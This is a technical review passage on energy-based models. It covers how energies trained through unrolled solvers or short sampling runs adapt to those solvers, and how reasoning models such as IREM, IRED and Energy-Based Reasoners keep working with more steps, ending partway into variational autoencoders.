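In *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method*, Amos and Yarats looked for this effect in a neural network. The task was to learn the curve x sin(x) for x between 0 and 2π. The network took x and a candidate y and returned an energy. The outer loss was the squared distance between the solver's output and the true value. Because x and y are single numbers, the researchers could plot the whole energy surface and see where it was low.

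Their first solver was gradient descent with the same settings as the parabola example: ten steps, a step size of 0.1 and a start at 0. The curve reaches its lowest value, about −4.8, near x = 4.9, so the energy's slope there must average about 4.8 over the ten steps. The loss does not constrain the energy beyond the point where the descent stops.

The second solver, the cross-entropy method, uses samples instead of gradients. It draws 100 candidates from a Gaussian distribution, selects the ten with the lowest energy, fits a new Gaussian to them and repeats. After ten rounds, it outputs the mean of the last Gaussian. Amos and Yarats made the method differentiable by replacing the hard selection of ten candidates with soft weights.

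Both networks reached the same training loss, but their energy maps looked very different. The energy learned with the cross-entropy method had local minima around the true curve, whereas the energy learned with gradient descent sloped from the starting point towards the answer and did not generally have a minimum there. When Amos and Yarats changed the number of steps after training, the gradient descent network's predictions soon became unreasonable.

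The sampling solver probably does better because it compares energies over a whole region. It reaches the right answer only if the energy is lower there than at the other candidates it draws. The network also has less room to tune this solver through the energy. Doubling E doubles the length of every descent step, but it does not change which ten candidates have the lowest energy. Amos and Yarats caution that a network can still overfit, in less obvious ways, to their method's settings, including the number of candidates, how many of them the method selects and how softly it selects them.

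In *NOVAS*, Exarchos, Pereira and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with code from Amos. Gradient descent again produced a very low loss but an energy that did not reflect the true curve. They view the ten steps as a faulty optimization that the energy network learns to compensate for, which makes the system resemble ordinary regression. When they changed the number of steps after training, the network lost accuracy because it had learned to compensate only for ten. The cross-entropy network remained accurate under the same test.

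Their own solver also draws candidates from a Gaussian, but it gives lower-energy candidates more weight and moves the mean towards the weighted average. It too learned the correct minima and stayed accurate when the number of rounds changed. It did so even when the training gradient passed only through the last of the ten rounds and the first nine were used only to find a good starting point. This suggests that the better energy came from how the solver samples nearby points, and that backpropagating through the whole search was unnecessary.

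### A different start, a different energy

A third group changed only the starting point. Sodhi, Dexheimer and colleagues (2021), in *LEO*, work on robots that estimate their position, or that of an object they push, from noisy sensors. The robots' software minimizes a cost over a whole path, and the solver is too complicated to backpropagate through. Sodhi and colleagues therefore train the cost with a contrastive loss, the negative log-likelihood. It treats exp(−E), scaled so that it adds up to 1, as a probability distribution and makes the right answers as probable as possible. Its gradient is

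∂E(y∗)/∂θ − average of ∂E(y)/∂θ over samples y from the distribution

The wrong answers whose energy this training raises are therefore the ones that the model currently considers likely.

To compare their method with unrolling, they returned to the curve x sin(x). They trained energies through unrolled gradient descent and through unrolled Gauss–Newton, a solver for sums of squares that usually needs fewer steps. They trained each version twice, starting the solver once at 0 and once at the right answer. All the networks reached a low final loss. When the unrolled solvers started at 0, their energies had several minima, some away from the true curve. Starting at the right answer produced different energies. With the contrastive loss, the energy had a single valley along the true curve in both cases.

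Starting the descent at the right answer does not guarantee that training will put a minimum there, as the parabola shows. A descent that starts at 1 and should end at 1 only has to stay where it is, which it does whenever the slope at 1 is zero. The slope and the outer loss are both zero whether the energy has a valley at 1, has a peak at 1 or is completely flat. Sodhi and colleagues see a related problem with implicit differentiation, which relies on the same zero-slope condition. If the energy is not convex, training may leave several minima, and the solver may later settle in the wrong one.

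All three groups used the same curve and judged the energies largely by looking at maps of them. Their agreement is good evidence that unrolled training can produce wrong minima while the loss is low, which the parabola shows on its own. Neither this agreement nor Sodhi and colleagues' robot experiments show how large the errors are in networks with thousands of outputs, where nobody can draw the energy. Sodhi and colleagues' method tracked positions more accurately than the methods they compared it with, but they left a comparison with unrolling to future work.

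### Adding to the training signal

Several changes to training can favor energies whose minimum is at the right answer. Amos and Yarats mention two that they did not test: varying the number of steps at random and using several starting points. Belanger, Yang and McCallum score every step instead of only the last, giving later steps more weight, though their aim was faster convergence. The table applies these ideas to the parabola, with a target of 1, a step size of 0.1 and squared error as the outer loss. The second column shows where training puts the minimum if the curvature is fixed at 1. The third shows which parabolas have an outer loss of exactly zero if training can also change the curvature.

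| What the outer loss scores | Minimum b with a = 1 | Zero loss with a free |
|---|---|---|
| Step 10, start at 0 | 1.535 | infinitely many pairs of a and b |
| Steps 10 and 20, start at 0 | 1.279 | only a = 10, b = 1 |
| Steps 1 to 10, start at 0 | 1.744 | only a = 10, b = 1 |
| Step 10, starts at 0 and 2 | 1.000 | only a = 10, b = 1 |

Training on a second step count also constrains the slope at the answer. If the output has to be right after both ten and twenty steps, the descent must reach the answer by step ten and stay there, which requires a slope of zero. The descent cannot do this in ten steps with the curvature fixed, so training reaches a compromise between the two step counts. If the curvature is free, training can increase it until ten steps are enough. At a = 10, a single step lands exactly on the minimum, and somewhat flatter parabolas with b close to 1 already have almost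 no loss.

Scoring every step rewards reaching the answer early, which does not require the minimum to be there. If training cannot make the valley steeper, it moves the minimum further past the answer, from 1.535 to 1.744, because a more distant minimum makes the first few steps larger. Scoring every step therefore improves the minimum only if the energy can speed up the descent in some other way. *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* suggests a more direct method for future work, which is to penalize the slope at the final point. This would add the term missing from the sum of ten slopes. The slope is also zero at a peak, however, so the penalty has to be combined with a loss that makes the descent reach the final point from somewhere else.

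Training from several starting points gives information about the energy on different sides of the answer. If one descent starts at 0 and another at 2, the energy has to slope down toward 1 from both sides. Even with the parabola's curvature fixed at 1, training from these two starts puts the minimum exactly at 1, although each descent still stops about 0.35 short of it. The minimum is right only because the starts lie evenly around the answer. Starts at 0 and 1 would put it at 1.268. In practice nobody knows the answer in advance, so the starts have to cover a wide region. Some later reasoning models combine varied starts and random step counts on a much larger scale.

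Contrastive terms directly constrain the energy's height at wrong answers, which the other remedies affect only through slopes along a path. Under the negative log-likelihood, the parabola describes a Gaussian distribution with mean b and variance 1/a. If the right answers in the data scatter around 1 with a variance of 0.04, the best fit is b = 1 and a = 25. Neither number depends on the step size or step count. The upside-down parabola is ruled out because exp(−E) would then grow without limit.

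In larger problems, the solver can influence the energy again through the samples used for the contrastive term. Sodhi and colleagues draw these from a Gaussian around their solver's current answer, so training may never sample a distant low-energy region and raise its energy. On their navigation task, a much slower sampler that does not rely on this approximation led to similar convergence. Some image energies depend much more strongly on short sampling runs.

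Contrastive training also does not adapt the energy to the solver. On the parabola with a = 25, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 overshoots the minimum by more at every step. The energy has its minimum in the right place, but the user has to choose a step size below 0.08 to reach it.

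## Reasoning models whose learned energy keeps working with more steps

A model that answers by descending an energy could take more steps on harder problems, such as Sudokus with fewer hints. The extra steps help only if the energy still leads to the right answer beyond the number used in training, and energies trained only on the output of a fixed step often don't. Since 2022, researchers have developed a line of reasoning models that aim to avoid this. The latest keeps improving for many times as many steps as it was trained with, which is some of the best evidence that a learned objective can describe its task.

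### Restarting from earlier answers

*Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model called IREM. Its energy scores a problem x together with a candidate answer y, such as two lists of numbers and their proposed sum. In training, y starts as random noise, goes through five steps of gradient descent and is compared with the right answer. At test time, the descent continues until the energy stops changing.

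The theoretical case for this design is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. In 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses with three variables each, a function that counts violated clauses is quick to compute and has its minima at the solutions. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a network that outputs the solution directly needs exponentially more computation in the worst case. So a compact and faithful energy exists, but training may find a different one. Du and colleagues also warn that five steps may end far from the minimum, so extra steps at test time could make the answer worse.

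Their remedy is a replay buffer, a store of earlier outputs. Some training runs start from a stored output instead of noise and take five more steps towards the same right answer. As outputs are reused, the loss measures the error after roughly 5, 10 and 15 steps in total, so the descent has to reach the answer and stay there, as with the parabola trained on two step counts. On a shortest-path task, the buffer cut the error from 0.0491 to 0.0287. With the buffer, extra steps reduced the error on several tasks, and the reduction was largest on harder versions. The researchers still had to choose a smaller step size for harder problems, so the energy did not work equally well with every solver setting.

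### Slopes near the answer and heights elsewhere

Backpropagating through the solver made IREM slow and unstable to train. IRED, the successor that Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, describe, does without it. IRED learns a sequence of ten energies, from smooth to sharp, and descends each in turn from the point where the previous descent ended. Training adds random noise ε of strength σ to a right answer and fits the slope of the energy at the noisy point:

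‖∇E(x, √(1 − σ²) y∗ + σε) − ε‖²

Moving downhill then removes the noise. Because this loss involves no solver run, training cannot tune the energy to a particular number of steps.

The loss has a gap of its own, however. It fits slopes only at noisy copies of right answers, so the energy may have a deeper valley around a wrong answer that those copies rarely reach. Du and colleagues therefore add a contrastive loss,

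−log[exp(−E⁺) / (exp(−E⁺) + exp(−E⁻))]

where E⁺ is the energy of the right answer and E⁻ that of a corrupted one. On Sudokus harder than those in training, this raised accuracy from 59.7 to 62.1 percent. Taking several steps on each energy, instead of one, had helped more, raising it from 45.1 to 59.7 percent.

Some of the remaining errors come from the energy itself: Du and colleagues found invalid boards with lower energy than the true solution.

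### Adding up the energies of small problems

An energy that describes one rule correctly should work wherever that rule applies. Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, test this by learning energies for small parts of a problem and adding them. In the 8-queens puzzle, a player places eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. They train a network on the rows of a single solved board, apply it to every row, column and diagonal, and minimize the total energy. For 3-SAT, they train on individual clauses.

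Dai and Du explain adding energies as a logical "and". If each energy is 0 where its requirement holds and a large number C elsewhere, the sum is 0 only where all requirements hold. Learned energies don't take exactly these two values, and Dai and Du caution that the result depends on the accuracy and relative scale of the parts. Suppose a broken row has energy 1, while valid rows have energies from 0 to 0.3. A board with one broken row and seven valid rows at 0 has a total of 1, while a board with eight valid rows at 0.3 has a total of 2.4, so the wrong board has the lower energy. With more parts, the gap between valid and broken parts has to grow relative to the variation among valid ones. Using the same network for every row at least puts all the terms on one scale.

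This makes energy values matter more than they do when there is only one energy. Oarga and Du add a contrastive loss because denoising does not guarantee that the right answer has the lowest energy. In 100 attempts at the 8-queens puzzle, the model found 6 valid boards with the denoising loss alone, none with the contrastive loss alone and 97 with both.

Their solver also uses the heights of the energy landscape, running up to 1,024 candidates in parallel and repeatedly replacing high-energy candidates with copies of low-energy ones. On the smaller 4-queens puzzle, it found 99 valid boards in 100 attempts with eight candidates, while five standard samplers found between 5 and 12. Adding energies creates many local minima, so an ordinary solver can fail even when the combined energy has a good global minimum.

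Using only the summed clause energies, the model solved 57 of 100 3-SAT problems with 20 variables. Further training on complete problems raised this to 91.

### Random step counts and step sizes

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, extended the approach to text, video and images. In their language model, the candidate y is a probability distribution over the next token, a word or piece of a word. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, scores how well y fits the preceding text. The descent starts from a random distribution. Training evaluates the prediction after only two or three steps, because longer runs were unstable, so the learned energy could easily have its minima in the wrong places.

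The version designed for longer descents has a replay buffer, noise in each update, a random number of steps and a random step size. Gladstone and colleagues removed these one at a time and measured how much extra steps reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on a bracket-matching task unlike the training text.

| Version | Improvement from more steps | Improvement with lowest-energy selection as well |
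|---|---|---|
| All four additions | 7.19% | 18.7% |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% |
| Fixed step size | −1.47% | 0.19% |
| No noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| No replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |

Extra steps helped only when training varied both the number of steps and their size. The replay buffer, which helped IREM, reduced the gain from a single longer descent. All four additions together gave the best result when the model ran several descents and kept the prediction with the lowest energy.

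Such selection also reveals errors in the energy. In models trained on less text, choosing from ten candidates was occasionally worse than choosing from two. Gladstone and colleagues attribute this to bad predictions that had low energy, a problem that shrank as training data increased. The models also do poorly when many answers are right. Hundreds of photographs fit a caption like "giraffe with a long neck", and the image model often produced a blurry image for such captions. The researchers suspect that training merges the low-energy regions around the individual photographs into one region around their average.

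The paper is best known for reporting that these models improve up to 35 percent faster than ordinary transformers as training grows. Many of those experiments used a version without any of the four additions, so they provide little evidence about whether longer descents reach better answers.

### Coming to rest at the right answer

In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) moved the descent to the network's latent state z, which holds one vector for each cell of a puzzle. An energy function scores z, and a linear decoder turns it into an answer. Each step adds noise to z, moves it downhill in energy and rescales its vectors to a fixed length.

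Training divides the descent into segments, and each segment starts where the last one ended. Most segments have between 15 and 21 steps, chosen at random, and a random step size between 200 and 250. The loss scores the decoded answer at each of the last seven steps, giving later ones more weight. A second loss, the convergence loss, uses the average relative change r in z per step at the end of the segment to compute

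p = 1 / (1 + exp((r − δ)/κ))

This score, p, is near 1 if the descent has almost stopped and near 0 if it is still moving quickly. Training pushes p towards 1 when the decoded answer is right and towards 0 when it is wrong. For Sudoku, δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.05. If z still changes by 10 percent per step, p is 0.95, and the loss is 0.05 for a right answer and 3.05 for a wrong one.

Unlike a loss on the output alone, this loss depends on whether the descent is still moving when it reaches the right answer, as it was on some of the earlier parabolas. It also discourages minima at wrong answers, which a simple penalty on the final slope would not. Because the energy learns from more than output quality, its success is consistent with the failures of plain unrolling.

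Chen and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of hard 9×9 puzzles, along with altered copies of them. They tested it on 422,786 others, counting a puzzle as solved only if all 81 cells were right. Training used at most four segments, or 84 steps. The table shows percent accuracy for longer runs.

| Segments at test time | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
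| One descent | 92.04 | 96.83 | 98.74 | 99.41 |
| Lowest energy of five descents | 99.15 | 99.69 | 99.84 | 99.90 |

The longest runs had 1,344 steps, sixteen times the training maximum. TRM, a recurrent network that learns its updates directly and has no energy, also improved with more computation, from 79.3 percent after 8 rounds to 92.1 percent after 320, so improvement with more steps does not alone prove that a model has learned a good energy.

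The energy can also be used to compare answers. Running several descents and returning the lowest-energy result was nearly as accurate as an oracle that uses the test labels to pick a right answer whenever one of the descents has found it. Stopping each descent once its slope was small gave the same accuracy with an average of 5.6 segments instead of 64. Descents that reached wrong answers typically kept moving and ended at higher energies, even though the model, unlike IRED, has no loss that directly compares the energies of right and wrong answers.

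The ranking failed at first on mazes, where the task is to find a shortest path. The energy is a sum of one term per cell, and training made the terms for path cells negative, so a detour could have lower energy than a shorter path. This fault does not appear in Sudoku, because every solution fills the same number of cells. Chen and colleagues used their knowledge that a good path is short to correct it, forcing all terms to be nonnegative so that unnecessary path cells raised the energy.

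The researchers changed one part of the design at a time to find out which parts mattered. The starting version for these tests scored 98.96 percent, compared with 99.41 for the full version, because it followed only one descent per puzzle in training. The full version followed two and learned from the better one.

| Version | One descent | Lowest energy of five |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 98.96% | 99.79% |
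| Learned updates instead of energy descent | 60.05% | 76.59% |
| Fixed step size | 97.59% | 99.39% |
| No convergence loss | 45.32% | 63.12% |
| Learned stopping signal instead of convergence loss | 92.42% | 95.56% |

Each figure comes from a single training run. The drop to 60.05 percent is strong evidence that the energy matters within this design, but larger recurrent networks without an energy reach between 87 and 98 percent on the same benchmark. The drop to 45.32 percent has more than one possible cause. Chen and colleagues say that the convergence loss prevents overfitting when training has no other signal for when to stop. A learned stopping signal reverses most of the drop, and the remaining gap of 6.5 points probably better estimates what the model gains from tying rest to correctness.

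Fixing the step size lowered the score by only 1.4 points, much less than in the language model. However, the test always used a step size of 250, which is at the edge of the training range. The experiments therefore show that the same solver can run for longer, but they did not include a different solver.

The model also handles problems with several right answers, on which the energy-based image generator had failed. On boards with some queens already placed, training every descent towards one stored solution gave 65.4 percent accuracy. Running two descents and training the better one raised this to 72.2 percent. Accuracy reached 100 percent when training also used the valid solution nearest to the descent as the target.

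### Low energy that decodes to a wrong answer

A latent energy is useful only if the decoder works on states at the energy's minima. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) gives an example of how this can fail. One network encodes the problem as a vector, and a decoder learns to turn that vector into an answer. A separate contrastive loss trains an energy over sequences of latent states. At test time, gradient descent adjusts the sequence to lower this energy, and the decoder produces an answer from the last state.

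On small logic problems with five variables, accuracy fell from about 95 percent when decoding the original vector to about 56 percent when decoding after the descent. The energy fell steadily but hardly correlated with correctness. Johansson attributes the drop mainly to a training mismatch, since the decoder was trained only on the encoder's vectors and the descent moved into regions outside that training. The loss for the energy also contained no information about whether the decoded answer was right.

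Energy-Based Reasoners avoid this mismatch because their decoder learns from states that the descent reaches. Leaving the solver out of training, as in IRED, is safer when the energy scores answers directly, because an answer, unlike a latent state, means the same thing whichever solver finds it. Johansson proposes also training the decoder on the descent's results, or keeping the descent close to the encoder's vector, but reports no results for either fix.

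The study is small and has some inconsistencies. One plot shows accuracy staying flat while the energy falls, which does not fit the reported decline in accuracy. The study defines accuracy as the share of clauses satisfied, but a random guess satisfies a three-variable clause seven times out of eight, so a score of 56 percent would be far below chance. The figure may instead be the share of whole formulas satisfied. The failure is plausible given how the system was built, but its size is uncertain.

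### New puzzles and harder puzzles

The 99.4 percent result on Sudoku-Extreme comes from new puzzles of the same kind as those used in training. It supports the claim that the energy has correct minima, but it does not test transfer to other kinds of problems. The mazes were also the same size in training and testing. The earlier systems were tested on some problems that differed from their training data in a known way.

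| System and task | Change from training | Similar problems | Changed problems | Best other method on changed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IREM, addition (error) | larger numbers | 0.0003 | 0.0021 | 0.1577 |
| IREM, shortest paths (error) | 15 nodes, up from at most 10 | 0.0274 | 0.0464 | 0.1083 |
| IREM, matrix inversion (error) | matrices that are harder to invert accurately | 0.0108 | 0.2083 | 0.2123 |
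| IRED, Sudoku (solved) | 17–34 hints, down from 31–42 | 99.4% | 62.1% | 28.6% |
| Oarga and Du, 3-SAT (solved) | 50 variables, up from at most 20 | 91% | 43% | 37% |
| Energy-Based Transformer, image denoising (decibels, higher is better) | noise setting of 0.2, up from 0.1 | 27.25 | 23.29 | 19.56 |

Addition transferred well, but matrix inversion hardly did, since IREM's error rose almost twentyfold and ended close to that of an ordinary recurrent network. IRED's Sudoku result lies in between. More steps considerably improved the score on the harder puzzles, but they cannot correct boards where a wrong answer has lower energy than the correct one. The comparison with other methods also needs some caution, because IRED reports 3.2 percent for SATNet on the harder puzzles, whereas Defresne and colleagues report about 86 percent for it on puzzles with 17 hints.

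For language, Gladstone and colleagues found that extra computation helped the model more the further the text was from its training data. Their model had higher perplexity than an ordinary transformer on text like its training data, 33.4 against 31.4, but lower perplexity on three of four other datasets. These results compare how well small models predict text, and they do not show that the energy ranks whole solutions correctly.

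Independent evidence is scarce. Yilun Du is an author of all five papers that report successes here, so none of them is an outside replication of another. Rudraraju reports in the 2026 blog post *Energy-Based Transformers* that no independent laboratory had published a replication of the Energy-Based Transformer ten months after the paper appeared. According to *Transformers Energized*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model needed about ten times as much computation as an ordinary transformer to reach the same perplexity, although it improved 3 percent faster as computation increased. The technology news site The Decoder points out that the predictions for larger systems are based on models with at most 800 million parameters.

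## Image energies trained with short sampling runs

A Sudoku energy only has to be lowest at the solution. A collection of flower photographs has no single right answer, and a model that always returned the image with the lowest energy would produce the same flower every time. Models that generate images therefore turn the energy into a probability for every image x, as Sodhi and colleagues' contrastive loss did for robot paths:

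p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If one image has an energy 1 lower than another, it is about 2.7 times as probable. The values of E matter here, as well as the locations of its minima, because doubling E leaves the minima in place but changes the probabilities. A known distribution determines E up to an added constant, so an energy fitted to the right probabilities would not have the ambiguity of energies trained only on a solver's output. In practice, training relies on a sampler, and the sampler's settings can reintroduce the ambiguity.

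### Training on the model's own samples

Maximum-likelihood training makes the training images as probable as possible. It uses the same contrastive loss, whose gradient is the average of ∂E/∂θ over training images minus its average over samples from p. The gradient does not require Z, which nobody can compute for images of realistic size, but it does require samples. The introductory guide *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) points out that sampling is therefore part of training.

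The usual way to get the samples is Langevin sampling, which is gradient descent with added noise:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (ε²/2) ∂E/∂x + ε zₜ

Here ε is the step size and zₜ is fresh Gaussian noise. The slope pulls the image towards low energy, and the noise keeps it from settling there. If the steps are small enough and the run is long enough, the sampler visits images in proportion to exp(−E), wherever it started. The survey *Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* (2025) states that the idealized process with infinitely small steps approaches this distribution as time goes to infinity.

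Training needs new samples after every update, so researchers stop each run early, often after about 100 steps. They then use the images in the gradient formula as if they came from p. If the run has not converged, the images come from a different distribution, which depends on the starting images, the step size and the number of steps.

### What happens when the run continues

In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020) examined energies computed by convolutional networks. (MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, is the family of samplers that includes Langevin sampling.) Short runs on these energies produced realistic images, but when the researchers continued the runs, the images became oversaturated and their energy fell well below that of real photographs. They found this defect in every earlier implementation they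 examined. Under these energies, most of the probability belongs to images that look nothing like the data.

They then trained two models on Oxford Flowers, a set of flower photographs, and followed long runs that started from real photographs.

| | Noise-started training | Persistent training |
|---|---|---|
| Start of each run | random noise | one of 10,000 stored images from earlier runs |
| Steps per update | 100 | 500 |
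| Step size ε | 1 | 0.015 |
| Noise during the run | none | full |
| Optimizer (learning rate) | Adam (0.0001) | plain stochastic gradient descent (0.0005) |
| Images at the end of a training run | realistic | realistic |
| Images after a long run | oversaturated | realistic |

The first model fails because training fits its slopes to the length of the sampling run. Nijkamp and colleagues found that with little or no noise, training adjusts the slope of E until the average step, multiplied by the number of steps, equals the distance from the starting noise to the photographs. The images move along nearly straight lines, and the run ends when they arrive. Similarly, the descent on some of the earlier parabolas passed the right answer on its tenth step. More steps do not help, because training makes the slope proportionally smaller.

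With noise of the right size, the slope of E can balance the noise instead. Nijkamp and colleagues recommend a step size close to the spread of the data in its narrowest direction, which is about 0.015 for 32×32-pixel images with values from −1 to 1. Starting each run from a stored image, where an earlier run stopped, reduces the computation needed. Runs that started from noise needed about 20,000 steps per update to get a similar result. Using stored images without enough noise made the results worse, because the sampler easily found images with lower energy than the data, and training then flattened E until it was nearly constant.

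The runs in the table differ in five settings, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the step count alone. The long runs also started from photographs and may never have left the nearest low-energy region. They are good evidence that real flowers lie in stable low-energy regions, but weaker evidence that those regions have the right relative probabilities. Tests on two-dimensional data, where the true distribution is known, partly fill this gap. The persistent method learned a close approximation of the true distribution. With noise-started training, the short-run samples had the right distribution, but the learned energy put nearly all the probability in a few sharp peaks.

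### Keeping the sampler and discarding the energy

In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, the same group (Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) concedes that its short run is a wrong sampler of a wrong model, but argues that it is a valid model in its own right. They treat the run's K steps as a K-layer network that turns noise into an image. The energy supplies the update in each layer, and the distribution p it defines is an "unreachable target" that gives the run a direction. After training, they keep the K-step run and discard p.

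They argue that when the training gradient reaches zero, the average of ∂E/∂θ is the same over the data and over the short-run images. If E is a weighted sum of image features, every feature then has the same average in both. The K-step run therefore reproduces the data's feature averages, but p in general does not.

The results were competitive at the time. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, a model with 100 sampling steps had a Fréchet inception distance of 23.0, compared with 32.7 for DCGAN, an adversarially trained generator. (This distance compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better.) The output of a short run still depends on its starting noise, so Nijkamp and colleagues could also search for the noise that reproduces a given photograph, or blend two faces by blending their noise, neither of which is possible with a fully converged sampler.

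They also trained models with different values of K on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects and animals. The third row below is the product of the first two.

| Steps K | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope of E along the run | 7.78 | 3.85 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Steps × slope | 38.9 | 38.5 | 44.0 | 48.5 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| Fréchet inception distance | 213.1 | 182.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 63.8 |

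As the number of steps increases twentyfold, the slope falls to about a sixteenth, so their product changes little. The data are the same in every column, but the steepness of the learned energy depends mostly on K.

Training with short sampling runs is a reasonable way to generate images, but it gives up most of the reasons for learning an energy. exp(−E) no longer estimates how probable an image is. Comparing energies is also unreliable, because an oversaturated pattern can have lower energy than a photograph. Picking the lowest-energy candidate, which worked well for Sudoku, could therefore pick the worst image. Other samplers can't safely use the energy either. Dai and Du describe how a single energy can fill in missing pixels by holding the visible ones fixed, and how adding two energies gives the product of their distributions. That product is correct only if each energy is the negative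 logarithm of a probability, up to a constant. Nijkamp and colleagues do not dispute these limitations, and write that they ultimately aim to learn valid energies.

### Why samples are best near the training run length

Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of the matching argument in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*. After a run of length k, the samples' distribution is p plus a correction that depends on the starting distribution, k and the energy, and that fades as k grows. If training reaches a point where its gradient is zero, the learned energy compensates for the correction, so samples drawn with the same update rule, starting distribution and run length as in training match the data's averages of ∂E/∂θ. If training stops a little earlier, the best run length for each average may differ from k, but it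 moves towards k as training converges.

A one-dimensional case shows the size of the effect. Let the data be numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let E = (J/2)x². The correct fit is J = 1. Suppose each run starts from a broader distribution with variance 4. With very small steps, the variance after sampling for a time k is

4 exp(−2Jk) + (1 − exp(−2Jk))/J

and training chooses the J for which this equals 1.

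| Training time k | Learned J | Variance after k | After 2k | After a very long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A short run has to shrink the starting distribution quickly, so training makes the energy too steep. If the run continues, the samples cluster around the minimum. In the first row, their average energy falls to 0.50, compared with 1.67 for the data. This resembles the drift of the flower images towards very low energy.

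A starting distribution narrower than the data instead makes the learned energy too flat. If every run starts at 0 and k is below 0.5, the noise doesn't have time to spread the samples far enough, even on a completely flat energy. Training then pushes J below zero, turning the parabola upside down, and Agoritsas and colleagues show that it diverges.

Two members of this group had already measured the effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, older energy models with one visible and one hidden layer. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained these models on handwritten digits, using sampling runs of 10 to 10,000 steps from random starts. After about 200,000 training updates, the models generated the best samples when run for about as many steps as in training. The same pattern appeared on eight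 other datasets. A model trained with 10-step runs produced all ten digits evenly when sampled for 10 steps, but far too many 1s when sampled for much longer.

The sampler needs more steps to converge as training proceeds, so a run length that is sufficient at the start can later become too short. In these experiments, runs of 10 steps became too short after roughly 1,000 updates, runs of 500 steps after 10,000, and runs of 10,000 steps after 100,000. An energy can therefore be accurate early in training and gradually come to depend on its sampler.

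The likelihood did not reliably indicate the problem. Decelle and colleagues also trained a model with 10-step runs that started from real digits. Its estimated likelihood was high, but it produced no recognizable digits from a random start. The model trained with runs from random starts produced good digits after 10 steps, although its likelihood was very low. A longer run from a new starting point would have revealed the problem in either model.

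### Later energy models

Since then, some researchers have chosen the useful run length deliberately. In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) trained image energies for three purposes with the same likelihood objective, changing mainly how the sampling runs started and how fast the learning rate fell. One model generated images best after about 250 steps. Another kept images intact for about 2,000 steps, long enough to remove the small changes that an attacker adds to fool a classifier. With longer runs, both eventually produced defective images. A third model, for estimating probabilities, remained stable for 50,000 steps or more.

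The second model uses short sampling runs to imitate long ones. Each update ran about 100 steps on stored images, and a stored image had a 5 percent chance of being replaced by a fresh one, so an image went through 2,000 steps on average. Hill and colleagues report that good image quality and accurate probabilities tend to conflict. Even their best generator had a Fréchet inception distance of 22.1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.2 for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages.

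*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) still uses short runs. It trains a much larger network on compressed versions of images, with a fixed number of Langevin steps from a fixed starting distribution, and calls the resulting sampler "efficient but biased". It also tunes the noise separately from the step size, so with small steps even an endless run would sample from exp(−E/T), where the temperature T depends on the tuning and is generally not 1. A larger network corrects neither source of bias, so its energies cannot be treated as log-probabilities without a test on long runs.

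Other methods avoid long runs by giving up some information about regions far from the data. Dai and Du show that score matching, which fits the slope of E at the data, is equivalent to training with samples taken one tiny Langevin step from each training image. The learned energy therefore doesn't depend on a run length, but training doesn't remove false valleys far from the data, and IRED's denoising loss had the same problem. Noise-contrastive estimation trains the energy to distinguish data from samples of a known noise distribution. In principle it recovers the correct probabilities, but in practice the noise has to resemble the data, or the classification is so easy that the model learns little.

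Equilibrium Matching, a recent method that the tutorial also covers, mixes an image x with noise n to get (1 − γ)x + γn, where γ is between 0 and 1, and fits the slope of E at that point to (n − x)c(γ). The factor c(γ) is zero at γ = 0, so the target slope is zero at real images. Training therefore encourages the descent to stop there, whatever the number of steps, which plain short-run training does not. But this slope is not the slope of a log-probability. Dai and Du point out that descending such an energy from random starts is different from sampling from exp(−E), so the method may improve the minima of E without giving its values a probabilistic meaning.

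Another option is to train a second network to produce the samples instead of the Langevin run. The accuracy of the energy then depends on how closely that network's samples match the energy's distribution as it changes during training.

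## Variational models that adapt to their own inference network

Most of the systems described so far run a new search for each input, which can take hundreds of steps. Amortized inference replaces the search with a network that predicts the result in a single pass. An objective trained together with this network can adapt to the network's errors, much as image energies adapt to short sampling runs.

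The best-known example is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a model of how data such as images arise. It draws latent variables z, which might correspond to the slant and thickness of a handwritten digit, from a simple distribution p(z). A decoder network turns z into a distribution over images, p(x|z). The posterior p(z|x) describes which z could have produced a given image, but calculating it usually requires too much computation. A second network, the encoder, therefore outputs an approximation q(z|x). In the simplest version, q(z|x) is a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each latent, which treats the latents as independent.

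Training adjusts both networks to raise the bound

L = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

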